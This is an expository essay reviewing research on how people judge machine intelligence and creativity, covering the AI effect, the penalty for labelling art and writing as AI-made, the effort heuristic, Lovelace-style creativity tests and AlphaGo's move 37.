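Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Wired* in March 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and people say, "Oh, that's just a computation." Brooks thought people discount an achievement once they understand how the machine did it, whereas Tesler thought the machine's success was enough. Language models succeed at many tasks although nobody can fully explain how, so if Brooks is right, people should be slower to dismiss them than they were to dismiss Deep Blue.

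Experts know the most about how machines work, so they are likely to be the quickest to dismiss a machine's intelligence. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted ordinary people as judges partly because he expected experts to explain it away.

### Reading about AI or about trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants as "The AI Effect" in 2023. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they got the idea when AlphaGo was winning and people who discussed its victories often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do.

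Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. They expected people to see ten of them as shared with AI, including logic, language and memory, and ten as distinctively human, including humour, love and holding beliefs. In a survey, 200 people rated humans above AI on all twenty, but the gap was much smaller for the shared ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than those who read about trees did.

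A result like this can be reliable but small. With about 400 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

In other studies, Santoro and Monin checked whether the effect came instead from thinking of something non-human as human-like, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In another study, they told people only that AI was improving, and the ratings rose again.

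Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would play down the attributes humans share with AI, but this did not happen. Participants who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential to being human as other participants did. This differs from Tesler's description, in which people stop valuing whatever machines can do. However, Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, not what takes intelligence. Someone could decide that love matters more to being human without thinking that chess takes any less intelligence.

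The participants also took part before most people had heard of ChatGPT. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by advances in AI.

The closest thing to a replication found nearly the opposite. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 920 people in China on *agency*, the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communicating. In one experiment, some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third group read nothing. All then rated how essential agency is for humans on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.65 in the group that read about capable robots,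 5.20 in the group that read about limited ones and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The first group's average was nearly half a standard deviation below the third's.

In the other two experiments, the Chinese participants again rated agency as less essential to humans when the text made robots seem more like us. Their ratings of feelings, desires and personality did not change. Santoro and Monin's participants instead rated the traits machines lack as more essential, and did not lower their rating of any trait.

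Xu and colleagues suggest that the lists of attributes explain part of the difference. Santoro and Monin's shared attributes included calculating and detecting sounds, which people have long expected of machines, so those ratings had little room to fall. In the Chinese experiments on feelings, every participant read about robots of some kind, which may have kept the ratings high throughout.

The wording of the question in the Chinese experiments is a bigger problem. Participants rated whether each ability is "more essential for humans versus robots" on a scale from robots to humans. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT plans well may rate planning closer to the robot end because it now seems important for robots, without valuing it any less in people. The results are weak evidence that people have changed their view of humanity.

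### Defending ourselves or learning about the task

Santoro and Monin explain their findings with social identity theory, the theory that people define their own group by contrast with others. On this explanation, the AI effect protects people's sense of being special. If AI is a rival group and catches up in logic, people can respond by giving more weight to love or humour.

The other explanation is that people learn something about the task. Deep Blue showed that championship chess does not require general ability, which gave people good reason to think less of chess as a test of intelligence.

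Learning explains the chess case well, but it does not explain Santoro and Monin's main result, because an article about advances in AI contains no new information about how much humour or love matters to being human. Defence could explain the result, but so could a simple contrast. People who have computers in mind may take "essential to being human" to mean "what sets us apart from computers", and so think of love and humour. An article about trees would not have this effect, because trees lack logic as well as love. People might draw this contrast without feeling threatened.

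Xu and colleagues tried to measure the threat itself. They asked participants how far they agreed, for example, that the differences between machines and humans have become "increasingly flimsy". Agreement averaged 5.10 among people who had read about capable robots and 4.09 among those who had read about limited ones. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for part of the drop in agency ratings. But none of the statements covered whether participants minded, so someone delighted that the boundary is blurring would get as high a "threat" score as someone alarmed by it.

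Their last experiment varied the threat directly. All participants read about progress in robotics. Some then read that the robots' behaviour is enough to show that they have agency like ours, and others read that it is not, because the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Which version people read accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings of agency. It also changed what they believed about robots, so even this small effect could come from learning rather than from threat.

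People do not always defend human distinctiveness when machines become more like us. In the studies described in *AI-induced dehumanization*, machines' social and emotional abilities led people to credit them with a human-like mind. The same people then judged real humans, such as employees, to be less human and treated them worse. This happened less when the machines had abilities that no human has, which made the difference between humans and machines obvious.

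Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone questioned 133 people before and after they saw ChatGPT deal with difficult questions. According to pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the participants afterwards rated their own minds more highly but the human mind as less unique. Some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

A better experiment would vary how much else the machine can do. Researchers could ask people how much intelligence an unfamiliar task takes, then tell them who or what has mastered it. One group would hear that it was a machine that can do nothing else, another a machine that is good at many unrelated tasks, and a third a person who is bad at almost everything else. If people are learning about the task, their ratings should fall when they hear about the narrow machine or the narrow person, but not the versatile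 machine. If they are defending human distinctiveness, their ratings should fall when they hear about either machine, probably more for the versatile one, but not the person. None of these experiments made that comparison.

The best available evidence on whether people are making excuses is what they said before and after a machine succeeded. Several researchers doubted the Winograd schemas as a test of common sense in 2011, years before any program could solve them, so they can't have been making excuses for a human defeat. Language models are harder to explain as a case of people learning that a task needs less intelligence than they thought. People usually discounted Deep Blue because it could only play chess, but that objection does not apply to a model that translates, writes programs and proves theorems. Monin told Simmons that people still greeted each new advance as "just mimicry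 and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before language models, that learning and using language requires no intelligence.

In the comments under Friedel's article of August 2026, one reader gave an unusually clear example of defensiveness, arguing that computers can never be smarter than humans in any field "since we invented them". The comment appeared on a chess site 29 years after Deep Blue's victory, which contradicts it. Another reader cited a magazine's test in which six AI programs failed to recognise an upside-down drinking cup. Friedel sent ChatGPT a picture of one, and it identified the cup instantly. Comments like these show that the defensive attitude exists, but not how common it is.

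### Do people think that chatbots think?

The ELIZA effect, a term that *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) credits to Hofstadter, is the opposite tendency. People readily talk to chatbots as if they were people, but they give much more cautious answers when researchers ask them directly whether machines have minds.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. On average, they placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, and low in *experience*, the capacity to sense and feel. They judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Chatbots have improved much since then, so the ratings may have risen, but these results are far from showing a widespread belief that chatbots are conscious. Surveys should ask about thinking and feeling separately, since people may grant a machine some ability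 to plan and still think that it feels nothing.

People can treat a machine differently from how they rate it on a questionnaire. Someone may rate ChatGPT the same as a rock and still thank it for its help. The two effects also respond to different things. Deep Blue's skill at chess did little to persuade most people that it had a mind, while ELIZA had very little skill but won its users' confidence by responding like a sympathetic listener. Even Kasparov praised Deep Blue mostly for seeming human, first for an "extremely human move" and then for its sense of danger.

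Asking people whether AI worries them also doesn't show whether they think it is intelligent. In the 2025 survey, people rated a self-driving Tesla highest of all the AI systems for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. A car can hurt someone whether or not it has a mind, so people have reason to fear it without believing that it thinks. Kasparov now attributes the progress of AI to brute computing force and says that the danger comes from "bad actors", because humans "still have a monopoly on evil".

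## Do people value work less when they think it cost no effort?

Critics of Deep Blue complained that it won by doing too much work. When a machine paints a picture or writes a poem, people are more likely to complain that it did too little, because the work appears in seconds and nobody struggled over it. Behind this complaint is the *effort heuristic*, the habit of judging a work better when one believes it took more effort. Psychologists had measured it years before AI art became common.

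### Poems, paintings and suits of armour

In one experiment in *The effort heuristic* (2004), the psychologist Justin Kruger and three colleagues gave readers the same poem but told some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18 hours. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more, thought it was better and expected a poetry magazine to pay more for it.

Another experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and to price it higher. The stated hours influenced participants who considered themselves art experts as much as everyone else.

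Kruger's team also showed people pictures of medieval arms and armour and told them that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on one piece. People rated the piece higher when the figure was 110 hours, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred. Judging work by effort therefore looks fairly sensible, since the hours give some indication of quality when the workmanship is hard to see.

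Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated two of the experiments. The painting result held up. The poem result did not replicate with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and a revised attempt on Prolific gave mixed results. This may be partly because everyone in the painting experiment heard both figures and could compare 4 hours with 26, while each reader of the poem heard only one, and few people know whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem.

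People don't always take effort as a good sign. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent, and found that what participants concluded from the effort depended on which idea they had in mind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, used twenty everyday creative drawings, where earlier experiments had used accomplished professional work, and reported an "effort-derogation effect". One possible reason is that when someone has laboured for hours over a doodle, an observer may suspect that they can't draw.

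### The same picture with a different label

Most experiments on AI art borrow Kruger's method, in which researchers show everyone the same work and change only what they say about who made it. This isolates the effect of the label, because paintings by people and by AI would also differ in style and subject. The *AI-label penalty* is the drop in ratings when researchers say the same work was made by AI rather than by a person.

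Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, took thirty AI-generated paintings from the website Artbreeder and randomly labelled each one "human-created" or "AI-created", so that a typical participant saw about fifteen of each. In one experiment, 149 people rated every painting from 1 to 5 on four questions. In another, 148 people did the same and answered five further questions about things such as effort. The human label raised the ratings on all four original questions in both experiments, but by very different amounts. Half of the paintings showed something recognisable and half were abstract, and the table compares the effect of this difference with the effect of the label.

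| Question | Gain from human label, first experiment (standard deviations) | Gain from human label, second experiment (points) | Gain from a recognisable subject, second experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| How profound is it? | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| How much is it worth? | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

A gain of 0.17 standard deviations would move an average rating only to about the 57th percentile, and one of 0.61 to about the 73rd. For liking and beauty, whether the picture showed something recognisable mattered three times as much as whether it was labelled as made by a person. The label mattered more only for worth.

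Reasonable participants could have produced much of this pattern. Who made a picture can affect what buyers will pay for it, even though the picture looks the same. Someone who expects a painter's canvas to sell for more than a generated image is forecasting the market, and may be right or wrong. (In 2018 Christie's sold an AI-made artwork for $432,500.) The penalties for liking and beauty are better evidence of bias, but they are smaller.

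Bellaiche and colleagues point out that the "penalty" against pictures labelled as AI-made could also be described as a bias in favour of people. An experiment with only two labels can't show which description is better, because nobody in it rates the picture without a label.

### When the penalty appears

Federico Magni and colleagues ran four label experiments and found a penalty in only two of them. Participants rated creativity on five-point scales:

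| Work | Participants | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Aboriginal paintings | 131 | 3.65 | 3.43 |
| Supermarket advertising posters | 303 | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Ideas for new businesses | 802 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Australian Aboriginal paintings | 808 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

Magni and colleagues suggest that people mark AI down for art but not for commercial work. They may be right, but the experiments also differed in how the work was labelled. Participants who judged the Aboriginal paintings each saw some labelled as human and others as AI, while those who judged posters or business ideas each saw only one kind of label. A direct contrast may bring out the penalty, as it may have in Kruger's painting experiment when people heard both 4 hours and 26 hours. The first set of ratings also included a scale from "very inauthentic" to "very authentic", and a machine's imitation of Aboriginal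 art is inauthentic in the ordinary sense of the word. The penalty was larger in the fourth experiment, which dropped that scale, so the scale can't be the whole explanation.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports sixteen experiments with 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Each participant typically read one poem or short story, was given one account of who had written it and rated it, so participants usually did not compare AI and human work side by side. ChatGPT had written nearly all the texts. In most of the experiments, the supposed human author was described only as "a participant in a prior study", not as a great writer. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, so a text that would have scored 5 out of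 7 would get about 4.7.

The researchers put much of their work into trying to shrink this penalty. They wrote stories in the first and the third person, had participants read beforehand about the impressive emotional abilities of AI, and asked some to judge artistry and others objective quality. None of this changed the penalty reliably. The penalty seemed smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not when the researchers tried again. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty worse in another experiment, but had no such effect in two further attempts.

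Readers rated stories credited to a person using AI about as low as stories credited to AI alone. In one experiment, researchers used five prize-winning stories written by people and told 1,572 readers that the author was a person, an AI, or a person using an AI. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered a story's rating by 0.393 points and the collaboration label lowered it by 0.390. Readers gave no credit for the person's contribution, at least when they were told nothing about what that person had done.

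The size of the project matters because smaller studies had given conflicting results. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Raj and colleagues, reported that the AI label made no meaningful difference to how people rated short stories and lowered ratings only for emotionally evocative poems. Bellaiche and colleagues list several experiments on art by other teams that found little or no penalty for the AI label. Results also varied among the project's sixteen experiments. In one, with 2,755 people, the label reduced how much they enjoyed the text but not how creative or good they thought it was.

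Abel and Johnson also point out that people say they prefer human work, but may not spend their money accordingly. Raj and colleagues tested this by offering 864 readers the chance to give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The label made no detectable difference to how many accepted. This result is weak evidence because ten cents is a small sum, and the plain AI label didn't significantly lower the story's appeal in that experiment either.

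The experiments ended in June 2024, and readers have seen far more AI writing since. Raj and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty will last.

### Does lack of effort cause it?

People do think that machines make less effort. Participants in Magni's poster experiment rated a human designer's effort at 5.32 and an AI's at 4.11, although the posters were identical. Magni and colleagues argue that the AI label lowers judgements of creativity because people assume the AI did little work. Researchers call this *mediation*, meaning that one thing affects another through a third variable, here perceived effort.

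To test the claim, they estimate two quantities and multiply them:

1. **The effect of the label on perceived effort.** The human label raised it by 5.32 − 4.11 = 1.21 points.
2. **The relation between perceived effort and creativity among people who saw the same label.** Someone who gave one point more for effort gave, on average, 0.25 points more for creativity.

The product, about 0.30, is supposed to be the part of the label's effect on creativity that passes through effort. Magni and colleagues used a more careful method and got 0.29. The result for business ideas was similar, at 0.25.

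These numbers are surprising given the table above, where the label made almost no difference to the ratings of posters or business ideas. For both results to hold, the AI label must also have raised the posters' creativity ratings by about 0.27 points in some other way, almost exactly cancelling the loss from effort. Magni and colleagues are right that mediation can exist without an overall difference. For example, people might be especially impressed by a machine that seems to have worked hard. But it would be quite a coincidence for opposing effects to cancel for both posters and business ideas, so a simpler explanation is needed.

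A simpler explanation is that the second quantity doesn't measure an effect of effort. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels caused the difference in perceived effort. But participants formed their own opinions about effort, and reported them only after rating all the posters. Someone who liked the posters might well say afterwards that the designer must have worked hard. Even if effort had no influence on creativity ratings, people would still assume that machines work less and credit the makers of good posters with more work. Multiplying the two quantities would still give a mediation effect of about 0.30, along with an equal and opposite effect that cancels it.

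In their last experiment, Magni and colleagues told participants that each painting was by a person or an AI and that it had taken a long or a short time to make. They assigned both details at random. Stated effort had some influence, as the longer time raised creativity ratings from 4.01 to 4.11. Changing the stated maker from AI to human raised them from 3.84 to 4.27, more than four times as much. Paintings that a person had supposedly made quickly scored 0.33 points higher than those that an AI had supposedly spent a long time on.

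Perceived effort could explain roughly two-fifths of the penalty. The longer time raised perceived effort by 0.66 points and creativity by 0.10, or about 0.15 points of creativity for each point of effort. If the AI label lowers perceived effort by about 1.2 points, as it did for posters and business ideas, creativity would fall by about 0.18 points. The full gap is 0.43 points, so something else must explain the rest.

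### Authenticity and threat

Raj and colleagues tested many possible explanations for the AI penalty, including effort, how human the writing felt, whether the author seemed to understand feelings, and authenticity. Many of them passed the mediation test. In an experiment about human and animal characters, for instance, the AI penalty became an advantage when the comparison was limited to readers who thought the author had made the same effort. Effort did about as well in the two other experiments that measured it. But the researchers chose authenticity because it explained the penalty in every experiment that included it, it was still associated with higher ratings after they controlled for the other candidates, and they thought it was the most elegant explanation for a penalty that appears with so many kinds of writing.

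Authenticity is a reasonable explanation, but if effort, emotion, meaning and authenticity can each explain the whole penalty, they can't all be separate causes of it, and the test may not identify the real cause. Readers who feel cool towards a story probably rate it lower on every question, so any one of those ratings will appear to explain the others. None of these experiments varied authenticity at random while holding the label constant, as Magni and colleagues did for effort. That would also be difficult, since "written by a machine" is close to what many people mean by "inauthentic".

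*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as AI-made. These differences were larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. The paper attributes the lower ratings to the threat that AI art poses to people's belief in human uniqueness, much as Santoro and Monin explained the AI effect.

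A sense of threat isn't needed to explain the result for people with strong beliefs, however. Someone who sincerely believes that only humans can create will rate a machine's picture as less creative because that follows from the belief. Raj and colleagues measured a sense of threat to identity in two of their experiments, and it didn't account for the penalty in either, while authenticity did in both. Their measure may have missed the kind of threat Millet and colleagues have in mind, which is to humanity's place in the world and not the reader's own.

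### A hundred hours for a lower score

*Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?* (Kamper, Lin and Holyoak, 2025) starts from a legal dispute. In 2022 Jason Allen won first prize in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made by giving the image generator Midjourney 624 text prompts and then editing the result in Photoshop. The United States Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it held that the underlying image had no human author.

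Kamper and colleagues told 119 students about Alex, an imaginary digital artist who produces an image, either with his own sketching tools or by prompting an AI, and then makes a new version of it by hand. They said that the original image had taken Alex 100 hours, 10 hours or less than 1 hour. The students rated the creativity of the new version at 2.10, 2.21 and 2.19 respectively on a five-point scale. The 100-hour rating was significantly lower than the others, but only by about a tenth of a point. The number of hours explained 0.4% of the variation in creativity ratings, while how much Alex had changed the picture explained 59%. Whether he had started with an AI image or his own made no reliable difference.

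Kamper and colleagues suggest that people associate creativity with spontaneity and so think less of prolonged refinement. Another explanation is possible, because the students judged the second version of a picture and the hours had gone into the original. If Alex spent 100 hours on a picture and then altered it, the alteration may look like a small addition to a finished work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people judge a work that took 100 hours to make, which was Kruger's question.

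The Alex experiments are more useful as evidence that the AI-label penalty has limits. Raj's readers marked down a story by a person using AI as severely as one by AI alone, but the Alex experiments found almost no lasting penalty for starting with AI. The students could see what Alex contributed because they saw the picture before and after he changed it. Raj's readers saw only the finished story, so they couldn't separate the person's share from the machine's.

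### Judging without a label

Label experiments can't show whether machines produce good work. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* quotes Raj making this point about his own project, which kept every text the same and changed only its supposed author. Judges have to compare the works without knowing where they came from.

Kamper and colleagues cite a 2024 poetry experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people did worse than chance at picking out the AI-generated poems and rated them more favourably than poems by humans. Scoring worse than chance means that readers could see a difference but misinterpreted it, taking the poems they preferred for human ones. Most interrogators made the same kind of mistake when they took GPT-4.5 for the human.

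Blind preference and the AI-label penalty are compatible. A reader may like a machine's poem better than a poet's when neither has a name on it, then like it a little less on learning that a machine wrote it. The blind result is the better guide to how that reader experiences the text itself. It doesn't settle which poem is better, because people who seldom read poetry may prefer the one that is easier to follow, and an expert judge might choose differently. But it does show that readers can like the machine's poems without being told anything about who wrote them.

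### When effort is good evidence

Effort is often a useful clue to the quality of human work. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, observes that paintings, papers and books usually get better when their makers spend longer on them, with exceptions such as a sudden inspiration that turns out well. Knowing how long a work took is most useful to someone who can't examine it properly, as with the blurred armour. It is much less useful to someone who can read the whole poem, since the poem is direct evidence of its own quality.

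Effort can also be a sign of skill, but less effort often suggests more skill. If two carpenters make equally good chairs, one in 10 hours and the other in 100, a buyer has no reason to prefer either chair, but an employer should hire the faster carpenter. Someone who knows only the hours might reasonably guess that the slower carpenter's chair is better. This may be why the experiments on human effort disagree. Cho and Schwarz's participants drew different conclusions from the same information because some were thinking about the work ("good art takes effort") and others about the artist ("good art takes talent").

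Sometimes the effort is a large part of what people want. Bellaiche and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which readers trusted the writer of an email less after learning that an AI had helped to draft it. The AI's help did not make the words worse, but a message of sympathy is partly evidence that the sender took time to think about the recipient. A reader who discounts the message after learning of the AI is making a sound inference about the sender rather than showing bias.

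Machine-made work breaks the usual connection between time and quality, because an image generator may take the same few seconds to make a dull picture as a striking one. The label "made by AI" also doesn't show how much work a person did, since Allen wrote 624 prompts and another user might keep the first image. To judge Allen's care, an observer would need to know about his prompts and editing, but that knowledge would not make the picture look any better. The Supreme Court's 1991 *Feist* decision similarly put originality above effort in American copyright law.

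Time is an even worse guide to what a machine can do. A program run on a chip twice as fast makes the same picture in half the time, and it is no less able. People still seem to apply the effort heuristic to machines, though. In Bellaiche and colleagues' estimates, each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.11 points more liking for paintings labelled as AI-made and 0.23 points more for those labelled as human-made. The link was weaker for AI, and they suggest that the heuristic may work only for human art. In Magni's last experiment, where the researchers assigned the times at random, the effect was nearly the same for both. A longer time added 0.11 points to the rated creativity of a painting by a person and 0.10 to that of a painting by an AI.

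## When does a machine's result count as creative?

The participants in the label experiments rated works for creativity without a definition of the word. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when a machine's result counts as creative, and many start from a remark made more than 180 years ago.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace explained the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. It would take its instructions from punched cards. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

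Lovelace thought that if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form the Analytical Engine could operate on, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She also noted that people could invent arbitrary rules, run them on the engine and get numbers they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining. By "originate" she must therefore have meant more than producing a new tune or an unforeseen result. She began the same note by warning that people tend to overrate a remarkable thing at first and then undervalue it when it disappoints them.

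Turing replied to several versions of Lovelace's objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own "original work" had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. Another is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this was largely because he calculated hastily. He would assume that two voltages were the same, forget that he had only assumed it, and be surprised by the result of the experiment.

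Turing's surprise at a machine's results is better evidence of his hurried arithmetic than of the machine's creativity. He expected critics to say that the creative act was his own, in finding the result surprising, and answered that the same is true when a person or a book surprises him. But when a book surprises its reader, the credit goes to the author. His point about teaching is much stronger, because if outside influence ruled out originality, nobody who had been taught could be original.

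Later in the paper Turing gave a more useful picture of originality, in which the ideas a mind receives matter less than how many it produces in response. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below its critical size. An idea presented to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, one idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same.

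### A test that depends on the designer

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that Turing's test breeds tricksters, and proposed one based on Lovelace's remark. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some work, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault.
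3. Its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the work.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built BRUTUS, a program that wrote stories about betrayal. They chose the theme because readers find it interesting, then worked down from there to the details. They could therefore explain why its stories were interesting, so the program fails their test.

A trained neural network is harder to judge, because its designers often cannot explain a particular output. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Mark Riedl (2014) reports the criticism that the test is still unbeatable, because anyone able to build the system could explain its work with enough time. Even if the system learns, they could deduce what data would have led to the result. Bringsjord does not mind this. He told Vice that if intelligence requires truly autonomous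 free will, it is very hard to see how machines could ever achieve it.

Whether a network passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If describing the training method and the data is enough, designers can explain every output and no program will ever pass. If they have to trace why the network gave this output rather than another, almost everything passes. A network may label a photograph of a cat as a teapot every time, for reasons its designers can't find, but nobody would call the label creative. The stricter kind of explanation also makes creativity depend on the state of research. A story that counted as creative would stop counting once better tools for looking inside networks let designers explain it.

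The test is more convincing as a reason to deny a machine credit than as a reason to give it credit. If the designers can explain a clever line by saying that they wrote and stored it, they deserve the credit, much as Block credited the look-up machine's pun to the programmer who had thought of it. Without such an explanation, there is one less reason to deny the machine credit, but that doesn't show that it deserves any.

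In the 2020 Mind Matters interview *Thinking Machines?*, Bringsjord admitted that neural networks are black boxes and so meet one of his criteria. He still ruled them out because, he said, they learn tasks that people already understand, such as keeping a car in its lane. He wanted a task for which nobody has an ordinary search algorithm, and said that a novel of the right sort would get his attention once he had checked that it contained no stored passages. This condition is not among his original three, and it soon became dated. Language models now write fiction and poetry on request, and readers who did not know the author have preferred a model's poems to those of well-known poets. Bringsjord could still ask how much of the writing the model had reused, or say that the poems are not of the right sort, but he would then be judging creativity by the quality of the work rather than by whether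 the designers can explain it.

### Stories to order

Riedl's own version does not depend on what the designer can explain. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints, and a referee confirms that an average person could reasonably meet them. His example is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is a story and meets the constraints. The story need not be better than an unskilled person's attempt.

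Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each time the machine succeeds. The machine's score is the number of constraints at which it first fails, averaged across evaluators. If it fails at four constraints with one evaluator, six with another and eight with a third, it scores 6. The test has no passing score, so it can rank machines but can't establish that any of them is intelligent.

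In 2014 Riedl could say that no story generator passed his test, because most of them needed someone to describe the world of the story beforehand. Current chatbots can write the talking-cat story in seconds. His constraints make the test hard to prepare for, which avoids the main weakness of IQ tests for machines. He also says that they make the test resistant to Chinese room arguments, but this is doubtful, since Searle granted that the man in the room could give perfect answers. Lovelace would not have been impressed by a machine that does well, because the evaluator supplies the boy, the aliens and the cat, and the machine does what the evaluator orders it to do.

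### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, held that a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind* she also distinguished three ways of arriving at one:

- **Combining** familiar ideas that people do not usually put together. Shakespeare's Macbeth describes sleep as something that knits up tangled cares, which joins rest to needlework.
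- **Exploring** what an existing style or set of rules allows. Bach's *The Well-Tempered Clavier* has a prelude and a fugue in every major and minor key, and shows how much the system of keys could hold.
- **Transforming** the rules, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. Arnold Schoenberg gave up the home key, the note to which earlier Western pieces return, and wrote music that made no sense under the old rules.

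A program can combine ideas by pairing words at random, but recognising the few pairs worth keeping is hard. Exploring suits computers well where someone can state the rules exactly, as in chess. Transforming seems closest to what Lovelace said the engine could not do, because a program that follows its rules does not appear able to change them. However, this depends on which rules one means. A machine can keep to the rules of a game while breaking the habits of its human players, as AlphaGo did at Go in 2016.

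### How AlphaGo chose move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally do this on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which players were conventionally taught was too generous because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath.

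Go is too large to search completely. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts a typical game at about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. DeepMind therefore used neural networks to narrow the search. The engineers trained one network, the imitation policy, on about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server to estimate how likely such a player was to make each move. On its own, it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. They then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself, and the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi. They also trained a value network on 30 million games of self-play to estimate who would win from a given position.

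At each turn in Seoul, AlphaGo looked ahead along many lines of play. It used the value network and quick simulated games played to the end to score the positions it reached. According to Silver (2016), the program decided where to look next by adding a bonus to each move's average result so far. The bonus was proportional to the imitation policy's probability for the move, divided by one plus the number of times the program had already tried it.

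An example with invented numbers shows how this rule can select a move that people hardly ever play. Suppose the imitation policy gives a conventional move a 30% chance and the shoulder hit 0.01%. The conventional move's bonus starts out 3,000 times as large, so the program tries that move first. After about 3,000 tries the two bonuses are equal, and if the conventional move's results are no better than average, the program tries the shoulder hit. If the positions that follow score well, the shoulder hit's average rises and the program keeps returning to it. AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often, so the positions after move 37 must have scored well enough to overcome a very low starting bonus.

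### What "1 in 10,000" meant

DeepMind's engineers estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37. Dean explains that this figure came from the imitation policy. It was therefore an estimate of what strong online players would do, not of how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to play it. Nobody had shown the position to 10,000 players, and a network can only roughly estimate the probability of such a rare event.

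A probability that small is also less remarkable than it sounds, because most open points in any position are terrible and strong players avoid them. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were open, so someone placing a stone at random would choose that point about 30 times as often as the estimate suggests a strong player would. The move was unusual because it was both unlikely and good.

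AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that another Go program, KataGo, analysed the game three years later and would have played one exchange of stones first, then the same move. This is good evidence that the move was sound, although it doesn't show that the move won the game. In Hassabis's match reports, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he had made while short of time.

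Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. According to Google DeepMind, it is known as "God's Touch". AlphaGo responded with a mistake, and Lee won. If that figure is evidence that AlphaGo was creative, it is equally good evidence that Lee was.

### What the players thought

Almost all the commentators said that no human would play move 37. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer it. Dean quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but that the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." On the same day the Go programmer Anders Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, also called the move, a shoulder hit, creative, and pointed out that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

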